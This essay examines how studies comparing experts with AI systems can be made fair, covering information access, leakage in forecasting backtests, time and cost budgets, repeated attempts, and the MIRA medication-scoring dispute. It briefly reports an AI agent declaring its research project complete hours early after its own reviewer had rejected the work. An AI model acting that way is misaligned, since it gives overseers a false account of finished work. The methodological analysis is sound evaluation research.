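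If Microsoft's doctors had also gained 8 points, they would have scored about 28 percent, and the ensemble's accuracy would have been three times theirs instead of four. This estimate is rough, because the clinicians in the AMIE study read the whole case and could list several diagnoses. Microsoft's doctors also couldn't call a specialist, and doing so might have helped them more than a search engine. But the gap was about 60 points, so the ban probably exaggerated the AI's lead rather than created it.

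### Designs that allow normal resources

The simplest way to satisfy both sides is to use unpublished cases. A hospital could remove the patients' identities from its own recent records and let everyone search freely, because the answers would not be online. This also keeps a model from reproducing an answer from its training data. The hospital would then have to establish the correct diagnoses itself, which the journal had done for Microsoft.

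If only published cases are available, researchers can build a fixed collection of textbooks, guidelines and articles that leaves out the test cases and any commentary on them. The doctors and the AI would both search this collection. This would be a little artificial, because doctors have their own favourite sources, but the researchers could check exactly what each side was able to find.

The smallest change to Microsoft's design would have been a second group of doctors. Half the doctors, chosen at random, would work under the ban and half with their normal resources. The researchers would record every search and report separately the cases in which a doctor opened the published article. The difference between the groups would show how much the ban reduced the doctors' performance, and readers could choose the baseline that suits their question.

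Researchers can vary the case file in the same way. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 159 radiologists each read 60 X-ray cases. Each radiologist read 15 with the X-ray alone, 15 with the patient's clinical history added, 15 with an AI's assessment added and 15 with both. This design can measure the value of each source of information, which a single comparison between doctors and AI cannot.

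Only the unpublished-case design addresses what the model remembers from training. Some of the models may have been trained on the journal's articles despite the journal's paywall. Nori and colleagues reserved the newest cases partly for this reason, and the AI did about as well on them as on the older ones, which is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation. In one caption, they describe the newest cases as "provably outside the training corpora". That is too strong, because they say in the text only that most of the 56 appeared after the models' training cutoffs, and published cutoffs are not exact.

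### How answers leak into backtests

Leakage occurs when a participant gets the answer in a way the test was designed to prevent. It is a particular danger in backtests, where participants forecast events whose outcomes are already known. Researchers use backtests because a live test can take months or years to produce a score. The AI has to forecast as though it were still, say, March 2024, but later information can reach it in several ways.

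A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer says it has no knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish this date to warn users about stale answers, not as a guarantee. The date may cover only the main training run and not user feedback collected later. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, denied knowing of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They couldn't confirm that the answer came from training data collected after the stated cutoff, because newspapers had discussed a November meeting in October and the model may have guessed.

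The release date is a safer limit, since a model can't be trained on text written after its release. Using it leaves fewer questions, mostly short-term ones, because newer models come out soon after their cutoffs and their successors follow quickly.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that researchers can't detect leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, although many use this check. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any of the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's training data is more up to date one month after its cutoff than a year after it, which gives the model a legitimate advantage on earlier questions that looks just like leakage. Equal scores before and after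 the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either.

Even a small leak of information about outcomes can distort a model's Brier score. Suppose a model would give an event a probability of 0.4 without the leak, and the event happens. Its squared error is 0.36. If something in its training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, leaked information that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome multiplies the error by (1 − w)². For a given w, the error falls most on surprising outcomes, where it would otherwise be large, and these are the questions on which a good forecaster can stand out.

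To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how the events turned out. One document stating the outcome per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and sixteen improved it by about 0.04. For real models, they looked for a sudden change in accuracy at the training cutoff, since accuracy should decline gradually if no outcomes have leaked. They found a jump of about 0.08 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant jump for several other models, though they could easily have missed leaks smaller than roughly 0.05.

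Forecasting systems usually search for news, so researchers running a backtest set the search engine to return only pages from before a certain date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested date filters on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. Even with the filter on, Google returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41 percent of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55 percent.

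The pages leaked later information in several ways. The owners of a missile database first published in 2017 had kept adding launches until 2023. A 2016 article had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. Some pages carried the wrong date, so a second check of the dates would not have caught them. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran leaked information by omission, because it ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

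The researchers then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had revealed the answer. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than saying 50 percent every time. With only pages that leaked strongly or completely, it was 0.108. If leaks helped that much on 41 percent of a set of questions and not at all on the rest, they would improve the average score by about 0.05. The effect could be smaller in practice, because the model saw the leaky pages alone and a real system would see them mixed with clean ones. The same model had also graded the pages for leakage, so it may have been unusually good at spotting the clues it had flagged.

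Filtering out pages that contain later information would still leave traces of it in the search rankings. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to the period before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Very few people outside China would have connected the two then. Even if the pages were old, the search engine ranked them using later information about what matters. A frozen collection of old pages solves this only if the software that searches it also uses no later information.

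A question's inclusion in a test can reveal its answer. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a backtest run in 2025 includes that question, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and no one could yet know that the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, had this problem.

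Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a different problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster who knows how the questions were made can safely answer yes. The researchers trained a small language model from 2021 on one set of news-based questions with four possible answers each. Without being given any news, it chose correctly up to 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

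A backtest should therefore include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test. Questions about the future are better still, because both sides can then search as much as they like. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, restricted the benchmark to questions whose answers were unknown when forecasts were submitted.

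### The forecasting claims of 2024

Four papers in 2024 reported that AI forecasters had approached, matched or beaten groups of people. Three of them relied on backtests, and the main issue later readers found concerned information.

The most careful study was *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It used 914 test questions, all published after its models' training cutoffs, and retrieved news only up to a simulated forecasting date. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline closes early only if the event happens, so setting forecast dates by the actual closing day could leak the answer. The study avoided this by choosing the dates without using that day. Its system had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better). The system narrowly beat the crowd, by 0.240 to 0.247, on the 22 percent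 of forecasts where the crowd was unsure, the question was fairly new and the system had found enough articles.

FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, published that September, praised this work but objected to the word "nears" in its summary. The original paper treated a difference of 0.02 as large, and the crowd led by 0.03. FutureSearch builds forecasting systems and disclosed that it would lose business if simple ones were already superhuman, but its arithmetic is correct. Paleka and colleagues later found that 3.8 percent of the questions in the same dataset needed no forecasting.

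In a paper by Schoenegger and colleagues, the AI side had less information than the humans. Its forecast was the median of 12 models, nine of which had no internet access, so the median usually missed recent news. Schoenegger and colleagues nevertheless reported that the models were about as accurate as a human crowd. However, they used only 31 questions, and their definition of "equal" was so loose that always forecasting 50 percent would have met it.

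Hsieh and colleagues compared people's forecasts from 15 April 2024 with AI forecasts made later, relying on Google's date filter to hide what had happened in between from the AI. We can learn little from this comparison, given the later audit of that filter.

In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at the Center for AI Safety reported that their bot, FiveThirtyNine, was 87.7 percent accurate (±1.4 points) on 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0 percent for the crowd. They called the bot superhuman because it matched the crowd, which they considered superhuman already. The bot ran on GPT-4o, which they assumed had no knowledge of events after October 2023, and used news from before each forecasting date.

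In the discussion under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, readers began to find problems almost at once. One reader searched Google for a possible Israeli attack on Iran, an example from the announcement, and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. The same reader later confirmed that the bot's code did check when a page was last updated, so the bot may never have received this article. Danny Halawi pointed out that GPT-4o knew Mike Johnson had become speaker of the House of Representatives in late October 2023, and that this was one of the test questions.

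Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141, which put the bot about halfway between the crowd and a forecaster who always says 50 percent. This contradicts the claim that the bot matched the crowd. Some readers wanted a second replication before trusting this one, but it is still the better evidence because its questions were further from the model's cutoff.

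Paleka and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had no proof that the flaws they found had inflated the published results. The later audit of search engines makes inflation much more plausible, because the effect it measured is larger than the 0.03 gap between Halawi's system and the crowd. AI forecasters have since roughly matched top human forecasters in live tests, so the boldest claim was about two years early, but these later results don't make the 2024 backtests any more reliable.

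### What a written case leaves out

Experts often pick up information that no one has written down. According to *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations*, experienced clinicians take in an emergency patient's skin colour, posture, breathing, voice and smell within a few seconds. A lawyer may notice that a client hesitates before giving a date, and a consultant may notice which managers go quiet when the chief executive describes the plan.

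These impressions can be informative. *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* tested a hospital scale for deciding who needs care first on patients with vague complaints such as weakness. Adding the physician's first impression of how ill the patient looked made the scale better at predicting who would die.

A text-only test understates the expert's advantage at work because it withholds from both sides information that only the expert would have in real life. In Microsoft's study, a doctor had to think to ask about the patient's appearance, but would have seen it at the bedside.

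Adding a written description helps only in part, because someone has to notice the signs first. Some of their meaning may also depend on how they combine. *Facial appearance associates with longitudinal multi-organ failure* found that in intensive-care patients, skin colour alone did not predict the course of organ failure, but it changed what the openness of a patient's eyes predicted. A note with only the word "pale" would leave out how the two signs combine.

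More information does not always improve judgment, however, as Sarbin's study of counselors suggests. Researchers who think appearance or tone matters should test it by giving some experts a video or live interview and others only the transcript. An AI that can process images or sound should get them too, since withholding them, as the AMIE study did, handicaps the AI. Unequal information is a small problem in forecasting, because people mostly work from the same written news as the models.

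### An information audit

A reader can check a published comparison by asking the same questions about each side. These are the answers for Microsoft's study.

| Question | The doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| What was in the case file? | Two or three sentences, then replies to their requests | The same |
| Could they see or hear the patient? | No | No |
| What could they look up? | Nothing online | Nothing; it could only ask questions, order tests or diagnose |
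| Whom could they consult? | Nobody | Simulated colleagues, all played by one model |
| Could they have met the case before? | Yes, if they read the journal | Yes for older cases, but unlikely for most of the newest 56 |

Forecasting studies need another row for other people's forecasts, because a model that sees market prices can repeat them. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, reported in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

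For each row where the two sides differ, the reader should decide which side the difference helps, compared with the situation the claim describes. Microsoft's table shows a fairly even contest if the claim is about ability. If the claim is about medical practice, the rows on the patient, reference works and colleagues all favour the AI, so its lead in practice is probably smaller than the published one. The row on earlier exposure is usually the hardest to fill in, because developers seldom disclose exactly what they trained a model on. If that row stays blank, the only safe test is to use unpublished cases or questions about the future.

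## Setting time, effort and cost for both sides

Two sides with the same information may still have very different amounts of time to use it. Giving both the same time limit may not make the comparison fair, because people and models work at different speeds. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI study of professional tasks, reports that the average task takes an experienced professional 404 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, which works out at about four and a half minutes. On the average task, a one-hour limit would leave the professional with an unfinished draft and give the model far more time than it used.

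Researchers can set the budget in four ways, and each answers a different question.

| Budget | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time | Who does better by a deadline? | One side may barely have started when the other has finished |
| Equal money | Who does more with the same sum? | The result depends on the price of an expert's hour |
| Each side's normal working conditions | Who would do better in this workplace? | The result may not hold in other workplaces |
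| A curve of performance against budget | At which budgets does each side win? | It needs many runs and many hours of expert time |

Giving both sides equal time makes sense when the situation sets the deadline, as in an emergency room. Giving them equal money suits a buyer, but it can produce odd comparisons. For example, $100 buys 40 minutes of an expert's time at $150 an hour, or around 130 attempts by GPT-5 at its GDPval cost of about 76 cents a task.

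### How the winner can change with the budget

In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a benchmark of research-engineering problems. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Both groups scored higher when they had more time. The agents were ahead at short time limits and the people were ahead at long ones, so the result of a study with only one time limit would have depended on the limit chosen.

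RE-Bench tested engineering, not advice. An engineer can run a program, see its score and try again, so extra hours bring more feedback. A doctor with a fixed case file or a forecaster waiting for an election gets no such feedback while working. More time may help them think or search, but it is less clear that such experts would overtake an AI by working longer.

METR (2026) later proposed measuring the crossover in dollars, as the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress. It tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. METR estimated that a 1 percent speed-up takes a human about $2,500, or roughly 16 hours of work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. It then ran six agents from a record set in March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each. Two made no real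 progress. The crossover was about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the six, and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and above those budgets people made more progress for the same money.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Raising the assumed cost of a 1 percent speed-up by people from $1,000 to $10,000 raises the crossover for Opus 4.8 from $120 to $14,400. The assumption is also shaky because METR left out two human costs, which makes people look cheaper than they were. The first was background thinking and discussion, which one contributor estimated at about 500 hours over a year. Spread over that person's 18 records, this is about 28 hours per record, more than the 24 hours that the two contributors reported spending directly on a typical one. The second was the human contributors' computing costs, which were modest, while computing made up most of the agents' costs.

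In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) found a similar crossover with newer models. They compared coding agents with past entrants in AtCoder Heuristic Contests, programming competitions that can last two weeks and score every submission. On one problem, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly and then levelled off. The ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook both.

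The comparison probably favors the humans, because the researchers picked these ten by their final results, which made them unlikely to include anyone who stalled after a good start. Each contestant's clock started at their first submission, so it left out any earlier thinking but included sleep. Still, the ten kept finding better solutions after the agents had nearly stopped, which a test lasting a few hours would have missed.

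A *half-life* curve shows how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute and succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, it should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that human success appears to fall more slowly. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but a mixture of strong and weak participants would produce the same pattern. Suppose half the people succeed at 90 percent of one-hour tasks and the other half at 10 percent, and each person's chance of failing is constant. The group succeeds at 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks, because the strong half still succeeds at 81 percent of the longer tasks. Researchers therefore need curves for individuals as well as for the group.

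### Limits that handicap the AI

A short time limit can also be unfair to the AI. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests agents on writing training tasks for other models. When one agent's limit rose from 45 to 180 minutes, its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The tasks had to be neither too easy nor too hard for the other model. The agent could check this only by running that model on its drafts, and it needed time to do so and revise them.

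Telling an agent its limit can change its score even if it never reaches that limit, because the agent plans around it. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, OpenAI's Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full time. The Claude models gained more as the limit grew. On an aircraft design task, some agents kept working after producing their best version and submitted a worse one.

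More time can lower an agent's score when it lacks information. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task in which agents estimated redshift, a measure used in astronomy. With no extra information about the task, a longer time budget lowered their average score from −0.429 to −0.713, probably because they pursued a wrong approach further. With some information about the interface, a longer budget raised the score from −0.605 to −0.380. Giving an AI plenty of time but little information about a case may therefore help it less than it appears to.

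Agents also leave time unused. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. To counter this, METR's software prompted its agents to continue. A fair report should state how much time each side was allowed, how much it used, and whether the AI was prompted to continue.

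Comparing different agents' running times doesn't show whether more time helps, because the agents also differ in ability. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 135 submissions by nine agents and found no evidence that longer runs produced better work, but the slowest agents were also among the weakest. To measure the effect of time, researchers have to give the same agent different time limits, as *AutoDataBench* did.

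### What checking adds in GDPval

GDPval covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts compared the AI's output with a human's without being told which was which. Many of the tasks produce documents or spreadsheets rather than judgments, but the same accounting for time, effort and cost applies to advice.

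The professionals reported how long each task would take in real life, rather than being timed, and reviewers from the same occupation checked and corrected the figures. The researchers priced this time at the occupation's median wage, which gave an average of $361 a task, but acknowledged that such experienced people probably cost more. For the AI, they used the recorded response time and the bill for running the model.

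By simple division, GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models were "roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts", but added that this comparison left out the human work needed in practice.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the time needed if a professional tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

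M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R is the time needed to check its work, w is the chance that its work is better than the human's, and H is the time a professional needs to do the task. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109 minutes, w is 0.39 and H is 404 minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, so trying the model first is only 1.12 times as fast as doing the task by hand.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
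|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest model and the only one that would have slowed the professional down. With these figures, a model has to win about 28 percent of comparisons for trying it to be worth the time spent checking its work.

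The formula is biased against the AI in some ways. It counts a tie as a failure and assumes that the professional then starts over. It also omits the time a supervisor would spend checking a human's work. If that also took 109 minutes, the speed-up for one try would rise from 1.12 to about 1.20. But the formula also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that go undetected. Experts who re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing work rated about 3 percent of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

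Models have improved greatly since the original study, in which the best one, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. If ties count as usable work and the other times stay the same, 84.9 percent gives a speed-up of about 2.3. Even a model that always won would reach only about 3.6, because checking would still take 109 minutes. Saving more time would require faster checking or accepting some work unchecked.

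A newer model isn't always better on such tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranks them using its own version of GDPval. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol and would be expected to win about 44 percent of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have scored lower partly because it did less work.

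### Repeated attempts

Suppose an AI answers a hard question correctly 30 percent of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five is correct is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. The extra attempts help only if someone can recognise a correct answer. Software can often be run to see whether it works, but a diagnosis or a legal opinion usually has no such test. A person who picks one of the five answers at random is still right only 30 percent of the time. Someone who picks a correct answer from 60 percent of the sets that contain one is right about half the time.

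Taking the most common answer doesn't always help. Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a question, each with a 30 percent chance of being right. If the wrong attempts all give the same answer, the correct answer wins a majority only 16 percent of the time, so the vote does worse than a single attempt. Attempts by one model are also seldom independent. If the model always gets the same 30 percent of questions right and the rest wrong, five attempts do no better than one.

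Checking can take more time than the attempts save. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes each, reviewing five attempts would take about nine hours, while doing the task by hand would take under seven. The table's last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 fails repeatedly on the same tasks, its true figure is lower than 1.39, although a professional who improves the instructions after each failure could raise it.

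Extra attempts can change how an AI ranks against people. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) cites an older test of ChatGPT on 509 neurology questions. ChatGPT answered 65.8 percent correctly on the first attempt, around the 26th percentile of human test takers, and 75.3 percent over three attempts, around the 50th percentile. A doctor using ChatGPT would not have an answer key for deciding when another attempt was needed, so the first-attempt score is the better guide to its value as an advisor.

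Extra attempts also improve a side's best result by chance, just as a larger field of bots does. If one side makes ten attempts and an equally skilled side makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins 10/11 of the time, or 91 percent. In general, the best of n attempts beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m). Liu and colleagues use this result to judge whether an agent learns as it works. An agent that learns should gain more from continuing than from starting again.

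Comparing the best of an AI's ten answers with a person's only answer is unfair, unless the AI picks its own best answer and the claim is about the whole system. An expert who repeats a case will remember it, so the closest human equivalent of a fresh AI attempt is an answer from another expert of the same standard. The fair comparison for ten independent AI attempts is therefore a panel of ten experts. If the AI instead revises its answer after feedback, one expert should get the same feedback and the same number of revisions.

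Researchers also have to decide whether to use the AI's budget for one long run or several short ones. On a puzzle about packing shapes, Liu and colleagues found that three medium-length runs beat both one long run and ten short runs with the same total budget. In *OWE-Bench*, however, two shorter runs did not beat one longer run on any task. The best split depends on the task, so researchers should use practice questions to choose it and keep it fixed for the real test.

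### Pay, incentives and fatigue

Experts in a study may not try as hard as they would at work. Suppose researchers pay $30 for each completed case, whatever the quality. A doctor who spends 30 minutes on each case earns $60 an hour, and one who spends ten minutes earns $180. The second doctor's score may reflect the payment scheme more than medical skill. Patwardhan and colleagues describe their experts as "well compensated", but a reader also needs to know whether better work earned more.

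A bonus for accuracy can help if it rewards honest answers, as one based on the Brier score does. A single prize for the best forecast on a question may encourage exaggeration instead. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, and everyone else forecasts 60 percent. By the forecaster's own estimate, forecasting 100 percent gives a 60 percent chance of winning the whole prize, while forecasting 60 percent means sharing it with everyone. A contest with one large prize can therefore make experts look overconfident when they are only responding to the rules.

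Fatigue mostly affects the human experts, because a model can start each case afresh. Microsoft's doctors each spent about seven hours making about 36 diagnoses. Seven hours in one sitting would be a very different test from an hour a week. Researchers should report the number of cases per session, offer breaks and randomize the case order for each expert. They can then compare accuracy on early and late cases. A decline suggests fatigue, although improvement from practice can hide it.

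The AtCoder results show that people's scores can rise a great deal with sustained effort, but not how much of the rise comes from time, motivation or talent. GDPval didn't vary pay or session length, so it can't show how much either affected its experts. A study could test the effect of pay at low cost by offering a randomly chosen half of its experts a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus didn't improve their scores, critics could not easily blame the experts' results on a lack of effort.

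### A simulation with a running clock

In most tests of diagnosis, the patient's condition doesn't change while the doctor or the AI thinks. Meincke and colleagues used a simulation in which the patient can get worse. Their agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, treated virtual patients with pneumonia, stroke, heart failure or low blood sugar. The standard limit was 20 minutes, and the clock kept running while the model worked out its next step. The researchers compared the agent's 60 attempts at each case with more than 14,000 runs by medical students and a single attempt at each case by one emergency physician.

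In the three emergency-room cases, the agent succeeded in 95.0 percent of runs and the students in 89.3 percent. This understates the agent's lead, because 79 percent of the student runs were on the stroke case, which was the easiest for them. Adjusted for the mix of cases, the gap was about 20 points. The students also had an advantage, because many repeated a case and could remember what had worked, while the agent had no memory of earlier runs. In the pneumonia case, 640 users made 2,175 runs, an average of more than three each.

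The agent was also faster, averaging 303 seconds against 484 for the students. Part of this lead came from the controls, because people had to find each action in nested menus, while the agent only had to name a button and the software pressed it. The physician ran out of time in the heart-failure case after spending most of it in the menus, so that failure is weak evidence of how the physician would treat a real patient.

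The pneumonia case gives an idea of how much the controls could matter. The physician and the agent both took about 31 steps, but the physician needed 725 seconds and the agent 443, or about 23 seconds a step against 14. The nine-second difference includes reading, thinking and using the menus, and the total time doesn't show how much each contributed. Though faster, the agent chose the simulator's diagnosis in only 55 percent of its pneumonia runs, compared with 94 percent for the students. It often chose sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, instead.

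A fairer version would record when new information appears, when the participant decides what to do and when the action begins. The gap between the first two is thinking time, and the gap between the last two is time spent working the controls. Researchers could then pause the clock during thinking to test ability, or let it run to test performance under time pressure. They could also let the physician give spoken orders to a trained operator, who would use the menus. That would be closer to a real emergency room, where other staff carry out many of the physician's orders.

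## Writing the task so that both sides answer the same question

Experts and models can do different tasks even when they have the same information, the same instruction and enough time. Professionals interpret an instruction according to the habits of their workplace. A doctor who has to write admission orders for a patient on 26 medicines may write "continue home meds" and leave a colleague to copy out the list. A language model follows its prompt more literally, so if the prompt asks for every medicine, it will probably name all 26. If the researchers then count the medicines each side named, the model scores 26 and the doctor scores zero. This gap doesn't depend on graders favoring long answers.

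Unclear wording can also put the model at a disadvantage. A person can often work out what the researchers want by asking or by looking at the practice questions, but a model may have only a single line of text.

### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied a distinction from linguistics to this problem in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a person or machine is capable of, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. Native speakers, for example, still make grammatical mistakes when they are tired. A low test score may therefore reflect a lack of competence, or the competence may be there and something about the test may have kept it from showing.

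Firestone gives the example of images that fool image classifiers. A classifier may label a pattern "armadillo" when a person sees only television static, but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, which may not include "static". When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such images with a choice of labels and asked which one a machine had picked, people guessed correctly more often than chance. Some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision was therefore a difference in the answers each could give.

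Firestone suggests putting the machine under human limits, putting people under the machine's limits, or giving each side a version of the task that suits it. The last option is often the most realistic for expert advice, since a doctor can speak an order and a model can write it as text. But it also needs the most justification, because researchers have to show that the two versions measure the same ability. In a case study from *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) show how researchers can misread a machine's results by taking human perception as the reference point.

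It is easy to abuse the distinction between competence and performance by dismissing an unwelcome failure as "only performance". To make that excuse credible, the person offering it should name the obstacle, remove it and see whether the score rises.

### A grammar test with and without instructions

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, did this for a test of nested sentences such as "The keys that the clerk near the doors holds are old." The verb "holds" has to agree with "clerk", although "doors" is closer, and "are" has to agree with "keys", eight words earlier. Previous researchers had found that language models handled the hardest of these sentences less reliably than people did.

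In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, first posted in 2022, Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and training, while the models had received only the test sentences, with no sign that anyone was testing their grammar. When Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt with much less content than the human training, the models consistently outperformed the people and continued to do well on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

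Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have started out no better than chance on the difficult sentences. The original study therefore compared trained people with untrained models.

A fair test of ability gives examples and training to both sides or to neither, since examples in a prompt may teach the model a skill it did not have, just as training may teach people. A test of performance under working conditions should instead copy the way people will use the AI. If a hospital will run it with a carefully written prompt, the test should include that prompt. A long prompt would make the AI look better than it will be in use if patients will type one hurried question.

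### MIRA and the missing medicines

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather et al., 2026) compared an AI agent called MIRA with doctors, who had the disadvantage. MIRA worked in a simulated hospital record, where it could question a patient, order tests, prescribe drugs, request operations and admit the patient. The 574 emergency cases covered eight diagnoses and came from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. A second language model played each patient, using the history in the record.

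Physicians worked through 311 of these cases, with one physician from each panel assigned to each case. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) says that both sides used the same eleven tools, with more than 85,000 possible actions. But the physicians typed questions into a chat window and worked through menus, tick-boxes and text fields, while MIRA called the underlying functions directly.

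*Nature* published the referees' reports and the authors' replies with the paper. In the paper's first version, MIRA listed 94.6 percent of the medicines patients had been taking before admission, and the physicians listed 5.1 percent. One referee objected that the scoring treated "continue home meds" as if the doctor had listed nothing, while MIRA's prompt told it to name every drug. The referee concluded that the gap "measures compliance with a system prompt, not clinical competence".

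MIRA's published instructions support this objection, since they include the line "Never state something like 'Request all pre-existing medication'" and require a full list each time. In the review file, Kather replied that the team had asked the physicians to prescribe the relevant medicines and not defer doing so. He accepted that the shorthand is common and efficient in emergency departments, and that some participants had naturally used it. It is unclear whether the physicians' instructions ruled it out as firmly as MIRA's did.

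The authors then rescored the answers, treating "continue home meds" and similar phrases as a complete list. They also recruited a second panel of physicians and measured precision, the share of listed medicines that really were on the patient's list. These are the final figures:

| Measure | MIRA | Board-certified panel | Original mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home medicines listed, no credit for shorthand | 95.2% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
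| Home medicines listed, full credit for shorthand | 95.2% | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| Precision, with credit for shorthand | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.2% |

Credit for shorthand reduced MIRA's lead over the board-certified panel from 94 points to 83, and its lead over the mixed panel from 90 to 77. The referee was right that the scoring was unfair, but the shorthand explains only a small part of the gap. For most of the medicines, the physicians wrote neither the name nor an instruction to continue.

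Kather attributes this result to emergency doctors putting urgent treatment first and leaving the full list for later, or for someone else. He cites one study in which emergency physicians spent a median of 2.2 minutes an hour on medication reconciliation, and another in which compiling the best possible list took a median of 24 minutes. If he is right, the physicians were doing a different job from MIRA rather than doing the same job badly. But boredom or a tedious interface could have produced the same result, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is correct.

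A referee asked whether MIRA had achieved its high score by listing too many drugs. The authors at first resisted measuring precision, because a simple calculation would count as errors the drugs that either side had correctly added to treat the emergency. When the referee asked again, they had a physician identify those drugs by hand and left them out of the errors. The result shows that MIRA was not padding its lists. It is less informative about the physicians, because without credit for shorthand the board-certified panel listed only 15 home medicines in all 311 cases, 13 of them correctly.

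The authors moved the medication result to the supplement. They now describe it as a measure of how complete the documentation was and warn readers not to take it as proof that AI is clinically superior. This reading is reasonable. A hospital could still find MIRA useful for drafting medication lists.

### The other objections to MIRA

Referees also criticised the original panel of four residents and two specialists. Kather replied that Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine and that residents provide most of the care in its emergency departments. The team still recruited four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years' experience, who worked through all 311 cases again.

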